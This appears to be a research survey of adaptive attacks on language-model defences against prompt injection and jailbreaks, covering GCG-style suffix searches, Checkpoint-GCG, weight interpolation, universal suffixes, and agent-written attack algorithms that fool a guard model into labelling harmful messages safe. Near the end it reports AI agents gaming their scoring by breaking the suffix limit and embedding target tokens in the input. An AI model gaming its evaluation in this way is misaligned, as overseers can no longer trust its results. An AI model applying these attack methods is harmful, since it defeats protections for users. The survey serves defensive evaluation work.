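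The experiments also suggest counting the attacker's budget in queries, which are all that the provider of a closed model can observe and limit. Jain and colleagues based their argument on GCG, which takes about 256,000 evaluations per suffix. The reinforcement-learning attacker uses 160 queries per request, in 32 sessions of five rounds, and the search stops at 800. Each of these queries takes more computation than a GCG evaluation because the attacker also has to run a large language model to write the prompt. A defence adds protection only by increasing the effort needed for the easiest attack that still works, so making GCG a hundred times harder gives little protection if an attacker can switch to a method that needs a few hundred queries.

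### Limits of the study

The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the requests, models and definitions of success vary. Nasr and colleagues used the benchmark from each defence's original paper where they could. The AgentDojo results come from 80 scenarios in three of the benchmark's four settings. An attack in these scenarios counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task, even if it didn't finish the user's.

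An attacker that learns from an automatic judge can also learn to raise its score without defeating the defence. In the tests of StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out CaMeL and similar systems, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection then can't add an action to the plan, so the attack is certain to fail. The researchers note that these systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful, and that a fair test would need scenarios in which the data must influence the plan.

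*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and other defences that control an agent's actions. The attacker knows the security policy and can optimise text to evade the monitor, fake the labels that record where data came from, or persuade a user to approve a harmful action. The test also measures how often the system asks for approval, since users who see many requests may stop checking them. A near-zero attack success rate under these conditions would be evidence that controlling actions works better than the earlier defences did.

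Developers of newer defences have begun to run adaptive attacks themselves. *SpanGuard* (2026) divides the data an agent receives into blocks and decides separately whether the agent may follow instructions in each one. Its developers tested it with two searches modelled on Nasr and colleagues' method. The greedy search never succeeded, but the evolutionary search succeeded 12.9% of the time, so testing with the greedy search alone would have missed the weakness.

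## Stronger searches against trained defences, 2025 to 2026

In 2023, Jain and colleagues left open whether defences for language models were strong or the available optimisers were weak. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested, but they ran GCG against only one of them, so the question stayed open for gradient attacks. Three related defences against prompt injection, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, make good test cases because their developers reported increasing resistance to GCG, and because anyone can rebuild or download the defended models and attack them with a better search.

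### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley is the first author of all three papers. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to older attacks on databases. An application joins the developer's instruction and untrusted data into one string, and part of the data can then be mistaken for an instruction. Database programmers solved their version of this problem by sending commands and data separately.

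StruQ does the same with a front-end program and a specially trained model. The front-end uses reserved tokens to mark separate sections for the instruction and the data. It also deletes exact copies of these markers from the data, repeating until none remain, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into another.

The training teaches the model to follow only the instruction section. Half the training examples are ordinary. In the other half, software adds a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake reply that makes the first task look finished. For these examples, the correct answer is a response to the original instruction alone.

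Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 208 tasks, each with an injected instruction to print the word "Hacked". Handwritten injections succeeded at most 2% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 58% on Llama-7B and from 99% to 56% on Mistral-7B. Adaptive attacks that used near-copies of the section markers hardly ever worked. Chen and colleagues didn't try to strengthen GCG.

StruQ's training loss is $-\log p(y_w\mid x)$, where *x* is the input with an injection and $y_w$ is the answer to the real instruction. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that minimising this loss is not enough for a language model. In an image classifier with ten labels, making the right label more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. But a language model can write a vast number of answers, so the right answer can become more likely while the attacker's answer stays almost as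 likely as before.

SecAlign therefore also trains the model against $y_l$, the answer to the injected instruction. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train models on human preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

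Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 because the two models are identical. If the log odds of the right answer over the attacker's rise by 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000, the loss falls to 0.31. At 50 nats it is below 0.01. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the attacker's answer to −140, and SecAlign to −300.

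The examples take no human effort to write. Software copies an instruction from one training example into the data of another, and the two original answers serve as $y_w$ and $y_l$. These are the success rates of the strongest optimised attack that Chen and colleagues tried:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

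GCG made little progress against SecAlign. On Llama-3, its average loss against SecAlign at the end of the search was higher than its loss against StruQ at the start. Chen and colleagues were surprised, and suggested that securing language models against prompt injection may be possible, even though image classifiers had proved hard to secure. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which attacks this kind of defence, also describes SecAlign as robust to almost all of GCG's injections.

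Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign harmed larger models more than the earlier tests had shown. SecAlign's training always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained this way sometimes returned an empty reply and completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks.

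Meta SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data instead, which raised this figure to 84.5%. The undefended model scored 59.8%. Meta SecAlign also uses the model's own answers as training targets, so that training doesn't push it towards another model's style. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5's answers, injections in one benchmark succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% with the model's own answers.

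AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 1.9% of test cases, and Chen and colleagues report that the model resists GCG better than SecAlign does. Nasr and colleagues' search later succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time.

All three defences train on simple injections prepared in advance instead of searching for attacks during training, because running GCG inside SecAlign's training is estimated to take thousands of GPU-hours even on a small dataset. Their resistance to optimised suffixes therefore has to generalise from handwritten injections.

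### Following the defence through its training

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) gives GCG a better starting point. GCG normally starts from a row of exclamation marks. Against a well-defended model, this may be so far from any working suffix that no single swap helps much. But fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and the early checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers usually save along the way) are still easy to attack.

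Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, which first appeared in May 2025, works through these copies in order:

1. Run GCG on an early checkpoint until a suffix works.
2. Use that suffix as the starting point for GCG on the next checkpoint.
3. Repeat until the search reaches the finished model.

If the search gets stuck on a checkpoint, it moves to the next one and starts from the best suffix so far. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to a suffix that works on the next. An auditor doesn't need every checkpoint. Yang and colleagues got the best balance of success and computation by choosing checkpoints according to the size of the training gradient.

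The Checkpoint-GCG study rebuilt StruQ and SecAlign on three models and attacked 50 tasks on each. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign. Standard GCG, with its usual 500 steps, succeeded 6% of the time against the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B. Giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used in total improved its results only slightly.

Three further comparisons also gave both methods the same number of steps, at least in the original search:

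| Test | Standard GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each of 20 varied injections, SecAlign on Llama-3-8B | 15% | 80% |
| One suffix for 198 unseen tasks, same model | 0% | 75.3% |
| That suffix used unchanged on Meta SecAlign 8B | 0% | 63.9% |

The universal suffix is the more worrying result for prompt injection, because an attacker who plants text in a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask. Meta SecAlign 8B's different base model and improved training also matter. Five more GCG steps on that model raised the suffix's success rate to 78.3%, while the suffix from standard GCG stayed at 0% after 5,000 more steps. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer to Meta SecAlign at all.

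Few real attackers have a developer's checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues present the method as an audit to run before release. The audit is informative because the checkpoints only help to find the suffix, which then works on the finished model without them. A success therefore proves that a working input exists and that standard GCG missed it, even with the same number of steps. Finding no suffix would prove much less, because Checkpoint-GCG is also a greedy search and can miss suffixes that work.

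An attacker may be able to do without the checkpoints anyway. If the weights are public both before and after the defensive training, anyone can construct intermediate models:

$$\theta_\lambda=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{defended}}-\theta_{\text{base}}), \qquad 0\leq\lambda\leq 1$$

At λ = 0.1, for example, the model has a tenth of the change that the defence made to its weights. Yang and colleagues built 51 such models between Llama-3-8B and its SecAlign version. When the attack used these models in place of checkpoints, it succeeded on 90% of 20 tasks in an average of 1,205 steps, only about two and a half times the usual number. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (70% to 97%) is far above 6%.

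Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could add the suffixes found in an audit to the training data. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the word "purple" suggests that this training would stop those suffixes but not ones found by a new search on the updated weights, so a developer would have to repeat the audit after each round of training.

### Other improvements on GCG

An earlier attack, I-GCG, begins its search on a hard request with a suffix from an easier one, and can change several tokens in one step. MAC combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps (momentum), so that one misleading gradient has less influence on the shortlist of candidate tokens.

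The position of the adversarial tokens also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the tokens either before or after the request, on 100 requests and five open models. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% compared with 45%), but less often on Mistral-7B (71% compared with 94%). A tester who tries only suffixes will therefore underestimate some models' vulnerability.

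Eddoubi and colleagues also tried finished strings in both positions, before and after the request. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests when used as suffixes on Vicuna, and on 73% when success in either position counted. However, strings from all the other models also broke Vicuna at least half the time by this measure. Perhaps almost any strange text before a request can break Vicuna. A test with random tokens could check this.

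An improvement reported in one set-up may not hold in another. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments introducing BOSS, each attack searched for one suffix to use on many requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached 43.7% and I-GCG only 29.8%. BOSS splits the search into many short ones, which raised these figures to 78.7% and 66.8%, a larger gain than most changes to the individual step have achieved.

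Ben-Tov and Sharif built TROPT, a software toolkit released in June 2026, partly to make such comparisons fair. They compared 14 search algorithms and limited each to 3 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of the arithmetic a computer performs. An original GCG run uses roughly this many on the four models they attacked. On each model, every algorithm tried to make the model begin its reply by complying with 15 harmful requests, with three random seeds each. They ranked the algorithms by the lowest loss each reached.

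| Algorithm | Average rank out of 14 | Difference from GCG |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | Samples candidates slightly differently |
| MAC | about 3.5 | Adds momentum |
| GCG | about 4.5 | |
| RAL | about 5 | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient |

Two algorithms had to differ by 1.48 ranks for the gap to be statistically significant. PAL's lead over GCG was significant, but MAC's wasn't. HotFlip came last. Searches that relax tokens into continuous vectors also did poorly, as did those based on beam search, though some of these stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute.

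By this measure, three years of work had improved the basic step only modestly. But ranks don't show how large the differences in loss were, and Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't tune each algorithm for each model.

Changing the search's target made a clearer difference. In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept MAC as the optimiser, attacked Google's Gemma 3 12B, and tested each suffix on 100 requests it had not been optimised for. Replacing the usual target response, "Sure, here is", with one from a jailbroken copy of the same model raised the median success score by more than half. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the score but made results vary more between runs. These results are consistent with the earlier gains from reward-based objectives against circuit breakers.

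### Algorithms written by AI agents

In *Claudini* (March 2026, since revised), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents improve GCG. The agents write search algorithms that produce the attack strings, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code. It started with code and results for 33 published methods. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it on a GPU with a fixed compute budget, and used the outcome to plan the next version. The agent chose the ideas itself, but the researchers could step in if it got stuck or cheated.

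The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI that reasons about a message before classifying it as safe or unsafe. The search looked for a 30-token suffix that made the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful query. Panfilov and colleagues then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

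The best earlier method, I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of these queries. The best algorithms from two independent agent runs reached 75% and 80%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the version from each run that did best on the 40 test queries. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the better run succeeded on 13 more queries than I-GCG and the new algorithms also had a much lower loss. An attacker would still have to get a harmful answer from the model that the guard protects.

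### The random-target task

The second experiment by Panfilov and colleagues involved no harmful requests. The agent's algorithms had to find 15 tokens that made a model output a specific, randomly chosen sequence of ten tokens. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so the task mainly measures how well an algorithm optimises. A solution should exist, because 15 tokens have room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them.

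The agent ran 100 experiments, starting on Qwen-2.5-7B and moving on to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B when progress slowed. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a program that searches for the best numerical settings of an existing algorithm. It tried 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best earlier methods.

The table gives the loss on new random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. It also gives results from a later test in which the best algorithms attacked Meta SecAlign 70B:

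| Source of the algorithm | Loss on new random targets | Success on Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method, default settings | 4.02 | not given |
| Earlier methods, tuned with Optuna | 2.45 | 82% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |

The paper's formula adds up the loss over the ten target tokens, but the reported values look like averages per token. Failed algorithms score about 12, which is the loss per token from guessing at random among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens. If so, a loss of 0.26 means the model gives a typical target token a probability of about 77%, and 2.45 means about 9%.

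Claude's sixth algorithm already beat every combination that Optuna tried. Optuna can only adjust settings, while an agent can also combine parts of different algorithms. Optuna's best settings overfitted: the loss fell on the training targets but not on new ones. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because Optuna did all its tuning on Qwen while the agent later worked with three models. However, Claude's sixth algorithm came from the Qwen stage, so the extra models can't explain its early lead.

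### From random tokens to Meta SecAlign

In the Meta SecAlign test, a 20-token suffix in the untrusted data had to make the model print "Hacked" instead of carrying out the user's instruction. The agents had not worked on prompt injection, Meta SecAlign or its base model. The best algorithms from Claude and Kimi still succeeded on all 50 instructions, though with a sample that small the true success rate could be as low as about 93%.

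Existing algorithms with better settings broke Meta SecAlign on 41 of the 50 instructions (82%), and the agents' algorithms broke it on the remaining nine. Much of the defence's apparent resistance to GCG therefore came from running GCG with poor settings or too little compute.

The 8B version of Meta SecAlign held up slightly better than the 70B version, with Kimi's algorithm succeeding 92% of the time and Claude's 84%. Searches against the 70B model were allowed ten times as much computation, but each evaluation of that model takes about nine times as much. The searches were therefore about equally long, and the larger model was no harder to attack.

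Both experiments used a one-word target, which is much easier to force than the tool call an attacker would need to control an agent. The algorithms also need the target model's gradients, which is one reason Panfilov and colleagues expect little serious misuse. They also don't consider the new attacks a major jump in strength. Their results don't show that the suffixes would work on a closed model, and Hofer and colleagues' GCG injections had not transferred to GPT-5.

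### What the agents contributed

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. Claude's best algorithm builds on ADC, an earlier method that starts with a mixture of tokens in each slot and gradually settles on one. Claude added a gradient-rescaling method from another paper. It also summed the loss over several parallel searches instead of averaging it, so that changing the number of searches didn't change the size of each step. Dozens of later versions changed only numerical settings.

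ADC belongs to the same broad family as the continuous methods that ranked near the bottom in TROPT, so a low rank at default settings doesn't mean that a whole approach is weak. The few new ideas mostly helped when a search got stuck, for example by randomly replacing some tokens once the loss had stopped falling.

The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier work. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5's best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Claude found one relevant published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

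Claude and GPT-5.5 also found ways to score well without improving the attack. In one run on the guard model, Claude eventually lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random seeds and started new searches from old solutions. The loss on the development query fell, but the results on other queries didn't improve. GPT-5.5 put the ten target tokens inside the 15-token input at the start, which lowered the loss without producing a better search algorithm. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison.

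### Automated attacks as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues propose that nobody should believe a new defence's claims until it has survived attacks developed by such agents. They call this a minimum because they expect better agents and a more flexible set-up to find stronger attacks. The proposal would correct a weakness in current practice, which lets developers run GCG at its default settings, report a low success rate and stop. The tests on SecAlign and Meta SecAlign show how misleading such a result can be.

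But *Claudini* automates only part of an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that someone must study each defence to find its weak point. The algorithms that broke Meta SecAlign came from agents that had never studied it. They succeeded because they were better at forcing a chosen output, and the defence relied on that being difficult. A model defended by circuit breakers can produce the chosen opening and still fail to give a harmful answer, so an agent that only lowers the target-forcing loss could miss the weakness and would need a score based on the whole answer.

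There is some evidence that agents have difficulty tailoring attacks to specific defences. Panfilov and colleagues cite AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark of 75 defences for image classifiers. The best agents succeeded against 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research code.

The result of such a test would also depend on which agent runs it. GLM-5.1 went through the same process and did worse than earlier methods tuned with Optuna, so a defence could withstand one agent's attacks but not another's. To be useful, a report would have to name the agent, the library of methods and the compute budget. The testers would also have to check for shortcuts and keep some test cases hidden from the agent.

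The proposal makes most sense for models with public weights, where attackers can run the same searches. If a hosted model failed the test, that would reveal a weakness but not show that outsiders could exploit it. The test also omits the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found most effective, which use reinforcement learning, language models or people and need no gradients. An automated gradient search is therefore a reasonable way to reject weak defences early, but a defence that survives one may still be insecure.

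Better searches could eventually help defenders too. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more efficient optimiser could make it practical to run attacks during SecAlign's training. Developers could then train against fresh attacks on the current weights, as R2D2 does, without using searches much weaker than an attacker's.
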